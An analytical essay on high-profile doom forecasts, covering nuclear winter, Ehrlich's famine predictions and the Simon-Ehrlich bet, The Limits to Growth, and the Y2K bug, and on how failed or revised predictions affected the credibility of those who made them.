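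The idea of nuclear winter suited a peace movement that was stronger than it had been in years. In the United States, the movement's main demand was a nuclear freeze, under which both superpowers would stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. Activist groups sent politicians large amounts of material on nuclear winter, and its promoters spent at least tens of thousands of dollars on public relations. *Nuclear Winter* (1985), an attack in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, linked the idea to the freeze campaign and portrayed Sagan as a prophet of doom. One of the promoters told the magazine that the US invasion of Grenada had helped them, because reporters who could not cover the fighting "had to come back and write about something else". Martin thinks the peace movement also influenced the research itself, since *Ambio* planned an issue on nuclear war during its revival.

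At first, attention brought money and official interest. Some officials were already concerned. A House subcommittee had held a hearing in response to Crutzen and Birks in September 1982, a year before Sagan's article. After the article, hearings multiplied, and Congress ordered the Pentagon to review the science in 1985 and again in 1986. Scouras and colleagues count eleven comprehensive studies over eight years, by more than 25 researchers in four countries, partly funded by the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation.

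Governments used nuclear winter to argue for policies they already wanted. Soviet officials declared it proven and, according to a political scientist who testified to Congress, drew only one lesson from it, that the United States should accept Soviet arms-control proposals. President Ronald Reagan cited it in support of his planned missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative. The Pentagon said in its 1985 report that nuclear winter strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war, which in its view meant maintaining deterrence.

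### A correction read as a retraction

Soon afterwards, Covey, Schneider and Thompson (1984), in *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war*, used a better climate model, a three-dimensional one with winds and oceans. They assumed that smoke with an optical depth of three stayed over the northern mid-latitudes for one to three weeks, and found that the interiors of continents could still fall well below freezing within days in any season. But the average cooling was smaller than TTAPS had predicted, largely because winds brought in warmer air from the oceans. Thompson and Schneider (1986), in *Nuclear winter reappraised*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, judged the most apocalyptic global outcomes extremely unlikely, and proposed "nuclear autumn" as a better description of the probable effects.

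The revised "nuclear autumn" figures were still severe. In 1990 the TTAPS team reviewed the evidence in *Climate and Smoke*. Turco and colleagues summarised their 1983 estimates as an average cooling over land of 10 to 25 °C, with a maximum of 30 to 35 °C in continental interiors. The improved models of the early 1990s gave an average of 10 to 20 °C over land, so the average had changed much less than the extremes. Where July normally averages 25 °C, a drop of 15 °C would leave the ground well above freezing but still ruin maize or rice crops.

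Many people took the revision as a refutation. In *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, published in the *Wall Street Journal* on 5 November, Seitz (1986) declared the theory dead and grouped it with the "Energy Crisis" and the "Population Bomb". Seitz, who was affiliated with Harvard's Center for International Affairs, opened with Sagan's own remark that apocalyptic predictions require higher standards of evidence than other predictions. That same month, *Nature* published *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies* (1986), which concluded that the published estimates of smoke were consistent with either minor or massive effects on climate. Thompson and Schneider objected to the idea that they had rejected the basic points about nuclear winter.

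Several of the critics had taken similar positions before. Edward Teller, who helped found the weapons laboratory at Livermore, thought that being able to fight a nuclear war was a way to prevent one. The physicist S. Fred Singer had disputed claims that supersonic airliners would damage the ozone layer. John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, had long attacked predictions of environmental doom. Among the proponents, Paul Ehrlich, lead author on the biological study that accompanied the TTAPS paper, had warned of ecological disaster for years, and Martin notes that his paper raised human extinction only in its summary and conclusion. Martin does not think this consistency makes anyone wrong, but he points out that the critics had built no models of their own and mostly criticized other people's.

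Some critics of the nuclear winter theory favoured arms control. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a hostile blog post that collects remarks by scientists and politicians, cites two of them. George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology complained that the theory misrepresented science to the public, and Al Gore thought it "too uncertain to justify changing strategic doctrine". An opponent selected these remarks, but they show that the manner of the campaign annoyed people who shared many of its aims.

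Sagan then made a public prediction that proved wrong. In January 1991, as war over Kuwait began, he warned that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, the smoke could rise high enough to disrupt the Asian monsoon and damage harvests. Singer debated him on television and expected the smoke to stay low and rain out within days. Retreating Iraqi troops set more than 600 wells alight, and some burned until November. The sky over the Gulf went dark at noon and temperatures there fell by 4 to 6 °C, but little smoke reached the stratosphere, and Asia escaped the predicted harm. Sagan admitted the error in his 1995 book *The Demon-Haunted World*. The episode showed that he could be confidently wrong about smoke, though it was poor evidence about a burning city, because hundreds of separate wells do not form a firestorm.

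### Why interest collapsed

*Nuclear winter* (2019), an encyclopaedia-style article, describes a decade without new papers after the failed Kuwait forecast. But the decline had started earlier. In the literature that Scouras and colleagues reviewed, publications peaked soon after 1983 and had dropped to one or two a year by 1987. The Kuwait forecast may have made a revival harder, but it can't have caused a decline that had mostly happened four years earlier. The 1986 revision fits the timing better. Research would also naturally slow once scientists had run the obvious calculations. Malone argued in *Nuclear Winter*, a letter to *The Scientist*, that a three-year study by 300 scientists had already resolved the question in 1985.

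Lawrence Badash's *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009), the main history of the episode, places the rise and fall of the science in the politics of the Reagan years and examines what happens when scientists take worst cases to the public. Paul Rubinson, in a 2014 article in *Cold War History*, pays more attention to how the American and Soviet governments used the theory for their own purposes. Scouras and colleagues draw on both, but think officials lost interest mainly because the Cold War ended, which made a large nuclear war seem improbable and reduced interest in nuclear issues generally. They give less weight to the impractical remedies, the mixing of science with politics and the persistent uncertainties.

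The end of the Cold War explains why there was almost no research between 1994 and 2006, when both arsenals were shrinking. It is a weaker explanation for why publications had fallen so far by 1987, although relations between the superpowers were already improving. It also doesn't explain why the Pentagon concluded in 1985 that nuclear winter gave it no reason to change policy. The Cold War was still on, research was still being funded, and there were no revised findings to cite. The department objected to the remedy, which was to give up most of the arsenal because of a computer model. Its officials believed that a large arsenal kept the peace, and the uncertainties gave them a respectable reason to refuse. Scouras and colleagues found that the positions of scientists and policy analysts on nuclear winter still closely match their positions on nuclear weapons.

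Sagan's publicity made that refusal easier. Scouras and colleagues trace the mixing of science and politics to the *Parade* article, which announced a frightening finding, implied that the defence establishment had missed it and suggested a policy that the establishment would never accept. Some officials could then treat the science as part of an anti-nuclear agenda. Most of the scientists involved had stayed out of politics, and Scouras and colleagues say that the charge that the theory was purely political has since been largely discredited. If Sagan had waited eight weeks, critics would have had one less complaint, but his proposal for the arsenals would have met the same resistance.

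Nuclear winter therefore lost standing mainly with officials. Scientists did not treat its proponents the way they treated Drexler. Nobody disproved the central claim that a large nuclear war could change the climate, and the researchers who revived it published in ordinary scientific journals. It is harder to establish how the wider public saw nuclear winter after 1991, and Scouras and colleagues excluded newspaper coverage and public opinion from their review.

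### The return since 2007

In 2007 Alan Robock of Rutgers University, Toon and their colleagues applied modern climate models to a war between India and Pakistan. They calculated that weapons totalling little more than one megaton, used on cities, would cool the world by an average of 1.25 °C for years and cut global rainfall by about 10%. They also modelled the kind of superpower war studied in the 1980s, and calculated that 150 million tonnes of smoke would cool the world by an average of 7 to 8 °C for years and cut rain and snow by 45%. That average includes the oceans, so it can't be compared with the larger cooling over land in the older studies. The old models had covered weeks or months, and the new ones suggested that the smoke would stay in the atmosphere far longer.

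The main challenge came from the Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. In 2014 Toon, Robock and others had estimated that a war between India and Pakistan would cool the Earth by 1.1 °C in the first year and by 1.6 °C at its worst. In 2018 a Los Alamos team led by Jon Reisner simulated the same war with the same climate model and found only modest effects in the first few years. None of its simulations produced a nuclear winter. The two groups disagreed about what happens before the smoke reaches the stratosphere. The Los Alamos team simulated the fire itself and found that much less soot rose high enough to last. Robock, Toon and a colleague replied that the simulated fire was not typical of a mass fire in a crowded city. Much of the dispute is about how much there is to burn in Indian and Pakistani cities, and whether it would burn as a firestorm.

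In 2020 a team at Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory, also simulated the fires. It found more high-altitude smoke and greater cooling than Los Alamos had, but the cooling ended sooner than in Robock and Toon's results. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, funded both laboratories, so funding cannot explain why their results differed. The revival's other backers included the Swiss foreign ministry, Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons and Open Philanthropy, which suggests that interest had moved to people who already wanted fewer weapons.

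Even some people who take global catastrophes seriously still have doubts about nuclear winter. *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates with 90% confidence that the next large nuclear conflict would cool the Earth by between 0.004 and 4 °C. It treats cooling of more than 10 °C as the extreme tail of possible outcomes. The effects of cooling within the estimated range would run from unnoticeable to a major famine.

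Congress ordered a new official study in the defence act for 2021, about 35 years after it had last demanded one from the Pentagon. The resulting National Academies report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (June 2025), examines four scenarios, ranging from a single explosion to a large exchange. Its committee found major uncertainties and data gaps at every stage, from the bombs to the effects on society, and recommended that US agencies support projects in which different groups run their models on the same problem. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the organisers wanted researchers to concentrate less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes. Martin had made a similar complaint in 1988 about the first papers on nuclear winter. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), published in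 *Arms Control Today* in October, described scientists as still divided.

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly also created a panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war, including those on climate, public health and farming. The UN had last carried out such a study in 1988. The campaign to ban nuclear weapons played a part in the new one, since the idea came from the scientific advisers to the treaty that prohibits them. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, reports that 144 countries, including China, voted for the panel, while Britain, France and Russia voted against. The panel consulted governments and campaigners in New York in April 2026, met in Geneva in September and must report in 2027. At its first meeting one of its deputy chairs, Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, told reporters, including The Japan Times, that he hoped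 to show nuclear states "through the power of science" that such a war would annihilate the human race. The National Academies' committee had not drawn that conclusion from much the same research.

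## Overpopulation and forecasts of famine

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, was famous for warning about overpopulation before he was lead author of the biological study that accompanied the first nuclear winter paper. According to Stanford Magazine's *Biologist Who Warned About Population Growth*, he taught a ten-week course that spent nine weeks on human evolution and the last on the planet's crowded future. Outside groups asked him to speak on that last topic, and David Brower, executive director of the Sierra Club, an American conservation group, then urged him to write a book. Ehrlich and his wife Anne, whom the publisher did not credit, wrote it in the evenings over three weeks.

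Ehrlich (1968), in *The Population Bomb*, began with how long a population takes to double. A country with 30 births and 10 deaths a year per thousand people grows by 2% a year. Adding 20 people per thousand each year would double the population in 50 years, but the added people have children too, so it takes only 35. Humanity had taken about 200 years to grow from half a billion to a billion, and 80 years to reach two billion. Ehrlich's revised edition of 1971 put the current doubling time at about 35 years. After 900 years at that rate there would be a hundred people on every square yard of the Earth's surface. Ehrlich called it absurd to assume that growth would continue that long, and used the calculation to show that it must stop at some point.

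Population growth could stop because people had fewer children or because more of them died, by war, famine or disease. Ehrlich thought the second was likely because medicine had cut deaths without cutting births. In Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, DDT brought malaria under control after 1946, and the death rate fell from 22 per thousand in 1945 to 10 in 1954. Rich countries had moved to smaller families as they industrialised, but he saw no sign of poor ones doing the same.

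All this shows that growth has a limit, but not that the limit was near. Ehrlich relied on a few years of harvests to argue that it was. Food per person had fallen by 2% in 1966, when the United States shipped a quarter of its wheat crop to India. He attributed the 1967 recovery largely to good weather, and thought that new varieties of wheat and rice could delay famine by a decade or two at best. He declared in the prologue that hundreds of millions of people would starve "in spite of any crash programs".

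Ehrlich changed his dates for the famines. In a 1967 article, quoted in the Washington Examiner's hostile obituary *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026), he predicted them for between 1970 and 1985. In the first edition of the book he put them in the 1970s, and in the 1971 revision in the 1970s and 1980s. He also forecast in the revision that at least ten million people, most of them children, would starve in each year of the 1970s.

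The book drew little attention at first, as the geographer Pierre Desrochers, a critic of Ehrlich, points out, and it came after a long line of similar warnings. It became widely known through television. SEJ's *A Bet, Five Metals And The Future Of The Planet* quotes Ehrlich telling Johnny Carson, the host of *The Tonight Show*, that 3.6 billion people were too many for the planet's "very delicate life support systems". He appeared on the show more than 20 times, and in over 1,000 news and television segments altogether, according to Stanford's *Q&A*. In 1973 the film *Soylent Green* showed audiences a starving, overcrowded New York in 2022.

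Publicity at first made the subject more respectable. Brower recalled in the book's foreword that people had once complained when he mentioned population in his speeches, but that a few years later they complained more loudly if he left it out.

### What happened to food and births

Famines killed between two and five million people in the 1970s, most of them in Bangladesh and Cambodia. Ehrlich's figure implied at least 100 million deaths, but the two numbers aren't quite comparable, because he also counted malnourished children who died of disease, and he cited an estimate that 10 to 20 million people were already starving each year. In *The Population Explosion* (1990), the Ehrlichs counted at least 200 million deaths from hunger and related diseases since 1968. However, Ehrlich had forecast a substantial rise in the world's death rate, and the rate fell from about 13 per thousand in the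 late 1960s to under 8 by the 2010s.

He was wrong about farming mainly because he underrated the new crops. Short-stemmed wheat can carry a heavy head of grain without falling over, so farmers could give it far more fertiliser. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Worldwide, cereal yields have grown from about 1.7 tonnes per hectare in 1968 to more than 4 tonnes now.

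Women had about five children on average in the late 1960s and have fewer than 2.5 today. Yearly population growth has fallen from 2% to below 1%. The population still more than doubled, to over eight billion, and it passed seven billion only about eight years later than it would have if it had kept doubling every 35 years. So Ehrlich was roughly right about population numbers for a generation. But some governments now worry about having too few people, and Moss (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich's Population Predictions Were Wrong. And Harmful*, lists Singapore, China, South Korea and Japan among the countries with very low fertility and shrinking workforces.

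### The wager with Julian Simon

Julian Simon, an economist at the University of Maryland, expected shortages to end with prices lower than before. He reasoned that when a material becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less of it, look for new deposits, invent substitutes and recycle. Ehrlich had once said he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in the year 2000. Simon replied in the *Social Science Quarterly* by offering to bet $10,000 that raw materials, including grain and oil, would not become more expensive in the long run.

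Ehrlich accepted in 1980 with two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren. Simon let them choose the materials and the period, and they picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten over ten years. Simon then cut the stake to $1,000. On paper, Ehrlich's side bought $200 worth of each metal at September 1980 prices. Ten years later they would price the same quantities again and adjust for inflation. Simon would pay the difference if the basket had become more expensive, and Ehrlich would pay it if the basket had become cheaper.

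All five metals became cheaper in real terms. In Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), Hannah Ritchie reports that prices fell by more than 60% for tin and tungsten, around 20% for copper, and by small amounts for nickel and chromium. In October 1990 Simon received a cheque from Ehrlich for $576.07, with no note, according to Kestenbaum (2014).

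People often misread the $576 that Ehrlich paid. Ritchie treats it as the amount by which the price of the $1,000 basket had fallen, a drop of 58%. But her own figures for the five metals show an average fall of only about a third, and Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy's *Luck or Insight?*, published by Human Progress, gives a real fall of 36%. The payment is consistent with these figures if it was in 1990 dollars. Consumer prices had risen by about 58% over the decade, so the basket would have had to cost about $1,580 to keep its real value. It cost about $1,004, which is $576 less.

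Later researchers asked who would have won in other periods.

| Analysis | Periods | How prices were measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | 99 ten-year periods, 1900–2008 | Against consumer prices | Ehrlich wins 61.6% |
| Kiel and colleagues | 84 periods of 25 years, 1900–2008 | Against consumer prices | Ehrlich wins 59.5% |
| Human Progress | 110 ten-year periods, 1900–2019 | In hours of blue-collar work | Simon wins 54.2% |
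| Our World in Data | Successive decades since 1900, each metal separately | Against consumer prices | Each wins about half |

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, concluded that Simon had been lucky, since the 1980s were among the 15 worst of their 99 periods for Ehrlich's side. But their periods overlap. The one starting in 1950 shares nine years with the one starting in 1951, so 109 years of prices contain only about ten separate tests, and six wins out of ten for Ehrlich's side prove little. Pooley and Tupy measured how many hours of work it takes to buy a metal, but the bet was about prices. Wages rose much faster than consumer prices over the century, so a metal can take fewer hours to earn even while its price rises against other goods.

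The terms also favoured Ehrlich's side in one respect. In *Better lucky than good*, Ross Emmett and Jesse Grabowski describe the bet as a short sale by Simon, a wager that gains when an asset loses value. A price can't fall by more than 100%, so Simon could win at most $1,000, but his possible losses had no limit. If a price is as likely to halve as to double, whoever bets on a rise gains 25% on average. Average winnings for Ehrlich's side over many periods are therefore weak evidence of growing scarcity.

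The bet tested Ehrlich's belief that a growing population would soon push up metal prices, which proved wrong. It could not test his forecast of famine, because the basket contained no food. Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, also objects that prices show how scarce resources are relative to one another, not how much remains in the ground. Ritchie finds better evidence for Simon in the longer record. The world now mines 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900 and 250 times as much nickel, at prices not very different from those of 1900. This makes early exhaustion of these metals unlikely, but it is little evidence about things that nobody sells, such as a stable climate or wild species. Ehrlich later offered Simon a second bet on 15 trends in such things, from carbon dioxide to the number of species. Simon refused because, according to Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and the Bet*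 (2026), the trends were too disconnected from human welfare. By a later count, Simon would have lost on 11 of them.

Opponents of environmental regulation still cite the first bet, and Kiel and colleagues found it in most textbooks on environmental economics. A second bet from the same year had the opposite result and never became as well known. The climate scientist James Hansen bet a sceptic, Hugh Ellsaesser, $100 that one of the first three years of the 1990s would be the hottest on record. Hansen won within six months. Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist who compared the two bets, quotes Ellsaesser as saying that Hansen had "lucked out" and that his own opinion had not changed.

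### *The Limits to Growth* and the dates it did not set

By then, critics had been treating Meadows's own work as a failed prophecy for years. In 1972 she, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens published *The Limits to Growth* for the Club of Rome, a group of industrialists, officials and scientists. The book used a computer model they had built, World3, to simulate how population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources affected one another from 1900 to 2100. In the "standard run", which assumed no great change in behaviour, industry grew until good ores ran short. Mining then took so much investment that factories wore out faster than anyone could replace them. Industrial output fell first, and food and population followed during the twenty-first century. When the modellers doubled the assumed resources, pollution caused the collapse instead. In other runs, with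 smaller families and limits on industry, the world settled into a steady state.

*The Limits to Growth* cautioned that its curves showed tendencies and were not predictions for particular years. It concluded that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years if trends did not change.

Critics of *The Limits to Growth* took their dates from a table in the book showing how long known reserves would last if consumption kept growing. Reserves that would last s years at present use last ln(rs + 1)/r years if use grows at a rate r. Known oil reserves would have lasted 31 years at the consumption of the time, or 20 years if consumption grew by 3.9% a year. The book also gave a figure of 50 years for reserves five times as large, to show that even huge discoveries add less time than people expect. Critics ignored that figure, added 20 to 1972 and reported that the book had predicted the end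 of oil by 1992. *Forbes* published a list of such dates in 1989, beginning with gold in 1981. Oil did not run out, and many writers declared the book refuted.

It had weaknesses. The economist William Nordhaus and others objected that models of this family contained no prices, so shortages in them never led anyone to find a substitute, which was the process Simon relied on. That objection does not depend on whether any predicted date has passed.

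Later researchers compared the scenarios in *The Limits to Growth* with data. In 2008 the Australian physicist Graham Turner found that the figures for 1970 to 2000 followed the standard run more closely than the runs with rapid technological progress or a stabilised world. In 2021 Gaya Herrington used data up to about 2019 and a later version of the model. She found the closest match with two scenarios, one with doubled resources and one with very rapid technological progress, and the poorest with the stabilised world. These comparisons show that the book had not failed by 1992, but they don't confirm the collapse, because the main scenarios differ little until about 2020.

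### Compulsion

Ehrlich called in his prologue for population control "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". Later in the book he wrote that the United States should have pressed India to adopt a proposal to sterilise every man with three or more children. He called this "coercion in a good cause".

India's government did something close to it a few years later. In June 1975 the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, suspended civil liberties, and her son Sanjay championed sterilisation. Officials received quotas. Some withheld teachers' salaries, and others refused people housing or licences without a sterilisation certificate. Doctors performed more than eight million sterilisations in the year to March 1977, and hundreds of people or more died after botched operations. Voters removed Gandhi that month. Sterilisations fell below one million the following year, so the scandal also hurt a programme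 that many people had used willingly.

China began its one-child policy in 1979–80. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traced the calculations behind it to Song Jian, a missile scientist who had learned about population models from Europeans working in the tradition of the Club of Rome. Chinese doctors sterilised about 20 million people in 1983 alone.

Ehrlich did not start these programmes. India had had an official family planning policy since 1952, and President Lyndon Johnson was using food aid to press for family planning before *The Population Bomb* appeared. *Nature*'s *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026) charges only that his emphasis on population growth, at the expense of other factors, influenced oppressive policies. In 1994 governments at a United Nations conference in Cairo turned away from population targets towards women's health and rights. After that, anyone who raised the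 subject had to make clear that they did not mean compulsion. Scientific American's *Population and Sustainability* adds that the bitter immigration debate helped to keep population growth out of national discussion in the United States.

### What a failed date takes down with it

A forecast of mass famine by 1980 assumes that population will keep growing, farmers can't keep up, families will not shrink and no government will act in time. When the famine doesn't come, at least one of these assumptions must be wrong, but that alone doesn't show which. A reader who knows the argument can still accept the arithmetic of doubling and give up the pessimism about crops, but someone who knows only that Ehrlich predicted famine knows no other part of the argument that might still hold. A missed date therefore does the most damage when many people have heard of a forecast but know little of the reasoning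 behind it, as was true of the audience television had produced.

The damage from a failed forecast also depends on how certain the forecaster sounded. Suppose someone gives a theory even odds, and would put the chance of mass famine in the 1970s at 5% if the theory were false. A decade without mass famine should lower their belief in the theory to about 34% if the theory implied a 50% chance of famine, and to about 2% if it implied a 98% chance. Ehrlich wrote that nothing could prevent the coming rise in deaths, so readers who took him at his word had good reason to drop the theory.

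Forecasters can protect a failed claim by postponing it. SEJ's *The Vindication of a Public Scholar* (2009), a notice of a magazine profile, says that Ehrlich's predictions have not come true, then adds "Yet." In 2015, Ehrlich told an interviewer that ecologists think about timing very differently from other people. This may be fair for soil or species, but *The Population Bomb* had said that the next nine years would probably tell the story.

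Critics then used the failure against other warnings, as Seitz did against nuclear winter. The historian Paul Sabin, whom Kestenbaum interviewed, wonders whether the bet poisoned environmental debate by leaving one side to promise catastrophe and the other to promise that everything would be fine. Palladium's 2026 essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* lists overpopulation in a series of predicted dooms that ends with AI, though it grants that each prediction deserves its own evaluation. AI forecasts that name a year could be used in the same way if they fail. These examples show how opponents used the failure, but not how many people believed later warnings less because of it.

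Ehrlich, unlike Drexler, kept his standing among scientists. He remained a foreign member of the Royal Society until his death in March 2026. According to *Betting Against Apocalyptic Thinking*, the Breakthrough Institute's review of Sabin's book on the bet, the Ehrlichs won more than a million dollars in prizes during the 1990s, while Simon's salary shrank after inflation. Biologists valued Ehrlich's research on how plants and insects evolve together, and many shared his worries about species and land. He lost credibility chiefly with economists, conservatives and readers who remembered the dates in his forecasts.

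Most of that loss followed from Ehrlich's own errors, though his fame determined how long people remembered them. He set the dates of his forecasts himself, whereas critics invented dates for *The Limits to Growth*, and he endorsed compulsory population control in print before India practised it on a mass scale. *Famine 1975!*, a 1967 book by the brothers William and Paul Paddock, was as wrong as Ehrlich's and had the date in its title, but few people now cite it against environmentalists. Popular association did more damage to *The Limits to Growth*, which was more careful than Ehrlich's book but got much the same reputation.

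Ehrlich also argued that his warning helped to prevent what it described, an example of the prevention paradox. *The Population Bomb Revisited* (Ehrlich and Ehrlich, 2009) maintained that the original book's basic message had become even more important. The claim of prevention fits badly with the book's prologue, which said the famines would come whatever anyone did. It also doesn't explain the improved harvests, since India bought 18,000 tonnes of the new wheat seed in 1966, two years before the book came out. The claim is more plausible for births. American funding for family planning abroad grew quickly after 1968, and the alarm probably helped to raise it. But fertility was already falling in South Korea and Taiwan before Ehrlich wrote, and it later fell steeply in Brazil, where the government never ran a programme to reduce it.

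## The year 2000 computer problem

Ehrlich could move his predicted famines to a later decade, but the year 2000 problem had a fixed date. Computer specialists had warned that on 1 January 2000 many programs would mistake the new year for 1900, a fault also called Y2K or the millennium bug. It began in the 1950s and 1960s, when computer memory was so expensive that programmers saved money by storing only the last two digits of each year. According to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, published in early 1999 by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, programmers expected the difficulty to disappear as owners updated their machines and software. But many owners kept the old programs, and programmers continued to store years as two digits.

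Suppose a pension office's program calculates ages by subtracting two-digit years. For someone born in 1935, it correctly gives 99 − 35 = 64 in 1999, but 00 − 35 = −35 in 2000. The program might reject the negative number and stop, or it might drop the minus sign, treat the 65-year-old as 35 and refuse the pension. Date comparisons also go wrong, so in 1999 a bank card that expires in 00 looks as if it expired 99 years ago. A program that took 2000 for 1900 would also get the weekday wrong, because 1 January was a Monday in 1900 and a Saturday in 2000.

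The thorough repair was to store all four digits of the year, which meant changing every file and program that used the date. A cheaper repair, called windowing, kept two digits and picked a pivot year. With a pivot of 50, a program reads 00 to 49 as 2000 to 2049 and 50 to 99 as 1950 to 1999. Systems with different pivots could still read the same date differently. If a bank used a pivot of 50 and its insurer used 30, the bank would read 40 as 2040 and the insurer as 1940.

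Faults could spread between organisations because they constantly send each other dates. A company that had fixed its own computers might still receive wrong dates from a supplier that had not. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said in June 1998 that every organisation in America might fix its computers and still have major problems. He did not know whether to expect a "bump in the road" or a worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*. The most frightening forecasts depended on failures in embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, aircraft and industrial equipment. If enough of these chips failed at midnight, the systems that relied on them would fail too.

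### The repairs and the panic

People interested in computers had known about the bug since the 1980s, but according to *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005), politicians paid it no attention until the late 1990s. President Clinton set up a council to coordinate the work in February 1998, and in April the Senate created a committee on the problem, with a Republican chairman and a Democratic vice-chairman. The committee held 35 hearings and wrote hundreds of letters to companies and agencies. It believed that the letters made senior managers take over work they had left to technicians. Congress also limited the liability of firms that shared information about the bug in good faith. When the United Nations held its first meeting on the subject, in December 1998, the chairman of Clinton's council thought that half of the 120 or so delegations did not know why they had come. By the following June,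 more than 170 countries were taking part, and nearly all had begun serious work.

The public heard a more dramatic story about the same fault. Some people expected "the end of the world as we know it", a phrase so common that believers shortened it to TEOTWAWKI, and a significant minority stored bottled water and canned food. A few welcomed the collapse they expected. The Baptist preacher Jerry Falwell sold a video guide to the bug for Christians, and NBC broadcast a disaster film about it in November 1999. The alarmed public and the engineers read some of the same documents. Webster (1999), who wrote *The Y2K Survival Guide*, commented on the Senate committee's early 1999 report in a press release, *Darker Than You Think*.

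Officials had to alarm managers enough to make them act without causing the public to hoard. The Senate committee warned that a loss of faith in banks could cause economic turmoil even if the computers worked. *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, in the Canberra Times, quotes a similar Australian view that the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence.

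Nobody knows exactly what the repairs cost. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), its final report, collects these estimates:

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget | US federal government | $8.34bn |
| Commerce Department | US government and business | about $100bn |
| International Data Corporation | United States | $134bn |
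| Gartner Group | United States | $150bn–$225bn |
| International Data Corporation | World | $320bn |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | World | $500bn |

The estimators had no common method, and many organisations assumed a cost of one dollar per line of code. Gartner, which gave the highest American figure, worked as a consultant on the bug. The totals also include new equipment that organisations would have bought eventually, so they overstate what the bug cost.

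### What failed

The worst documented harm happened at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield. *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* (Herbert, 2001), published in The Independent, reports that the hospital's software miscalculated the ages of pregnant women from 4 January to 24 May 2000. Age is the main factor in estimating the chance that a baby has Down's syndrome. The hospital wrongly told about 150 high-risk women that they were at low risk. Four of them gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome, and two others had late abortions. The hospital had noticed odd results but "just thought it was a different mixture of women coming through". It found the error in a routine audit.

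Elsewhere the failures were mostly small. A ground station that handled data from American intelligence satellites broke down shortly after midnight Greenwich Mean Time. About $50m in payments from Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, arrived a day late. In Delaware 800 slot machines shut down because they read the year as 1900, and in eastern Russia a failed boiler pump left 8,900 people without heat. Some repairs also caused problems, as when new software filled the government pages of Milwaukee's telephone directory with errors.

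The Senate committee took these examples from news services and other sources it considered reliable, but it could not check each one or confirm that the bug had caused it. It also thought the list was incomplete, since companies had no reason to publicize their failures. On the official international website, 32 countries reported no incidents, though the press had reported problems in many of them. Bennett told the Senate that many people abroad had been too embarrassed to talk, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

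### Whether the danger was exaggerated

John Quiggin, an economist at the University of Queensland, was one of the few people who said before 2000 that the danger was exaggerated. He accepts that the repairs prevented some relatively minor problems, but thinks most of the money spent specifically on the bug was wasted. He thinks most organisations should have used "fix on failure", waiting for a program to go wrong before mending it, except for a few systems that must never stop.

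Quiggin had several reasons to doubt that critical systems would fail in 2000. Organisations deal with computer errors all the time, and engineers design vital equipment to fail safely. For example, level crossing barriers drop if the power goes off. Embedded chips were unlikely to depend on the date, because changing a battery would reset it. The failures also should not all have come at midnight, since accounting programs look ahead and many organisations started their 2000 financial year in 1999. Gartner had forecast that 35% of failures would come in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. No critical system failed in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero.

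That estimate is too confident. If failures occur independently and three were expected in 1999, there was a 5% chance (e⁻³) of seeing none, and Gartner's proportions would then imply five or six in 2000. Many critical systems had also undergone repairs by then. But five or six failures would fall far short of a collapse, so the argument works well against the apocalyptic forecasts.

Quiggin's best evidence comes from places that did little about the bug. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Italy had some failures, including a court in Bari that lost its 1999 data, but no serious disruption. Schools and small businesses in English-speaking countries that had ignored the bug also reopened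 with few problems. Some engineers had expected this, and at least one who had worked on the bug wrote beforehand that small firms that did nothing seemed to be acting rationally.

The Senate committee admitted that it was surprised by how few problems occurred abroad. It suggested that other countries depended less on computers, had done more work in the last two months than anyone realised, and had borrowed tools and experience from the Americans. Many had switched to manual operation or had extra staff standing by. Quiggin replied that computers were widespread in Italy, and that countries with older machines should have suffered more. He also asked why Australia had not waited too, if countries that started late could borrow the solutions so easily. Somebody had to develop the tools first, but this does not explain why every rich English-speaking country needed to hurry.

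Programmers were still defending the repair work 25 years later, in the comments on Quiggin's blog post *Y2K*. One who had worked on medical laboratory software said his team had found faults that would have affected a company testing samples for millions of patients. He feared what would happen if many instruments failed at once, because samples perish and some tests are urgent. Quiggin accepted that the work had succeeded for large organisations with critical systems. His own experience was on the board of a government body that mainly produced reports, where official advice included checking the microwave ovens.

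The Sheffield case shows a weakness in "fix on failure", which only works if somebody notices the failure. The hospital's program kept running and gave believable but wrong answers for more than four months.

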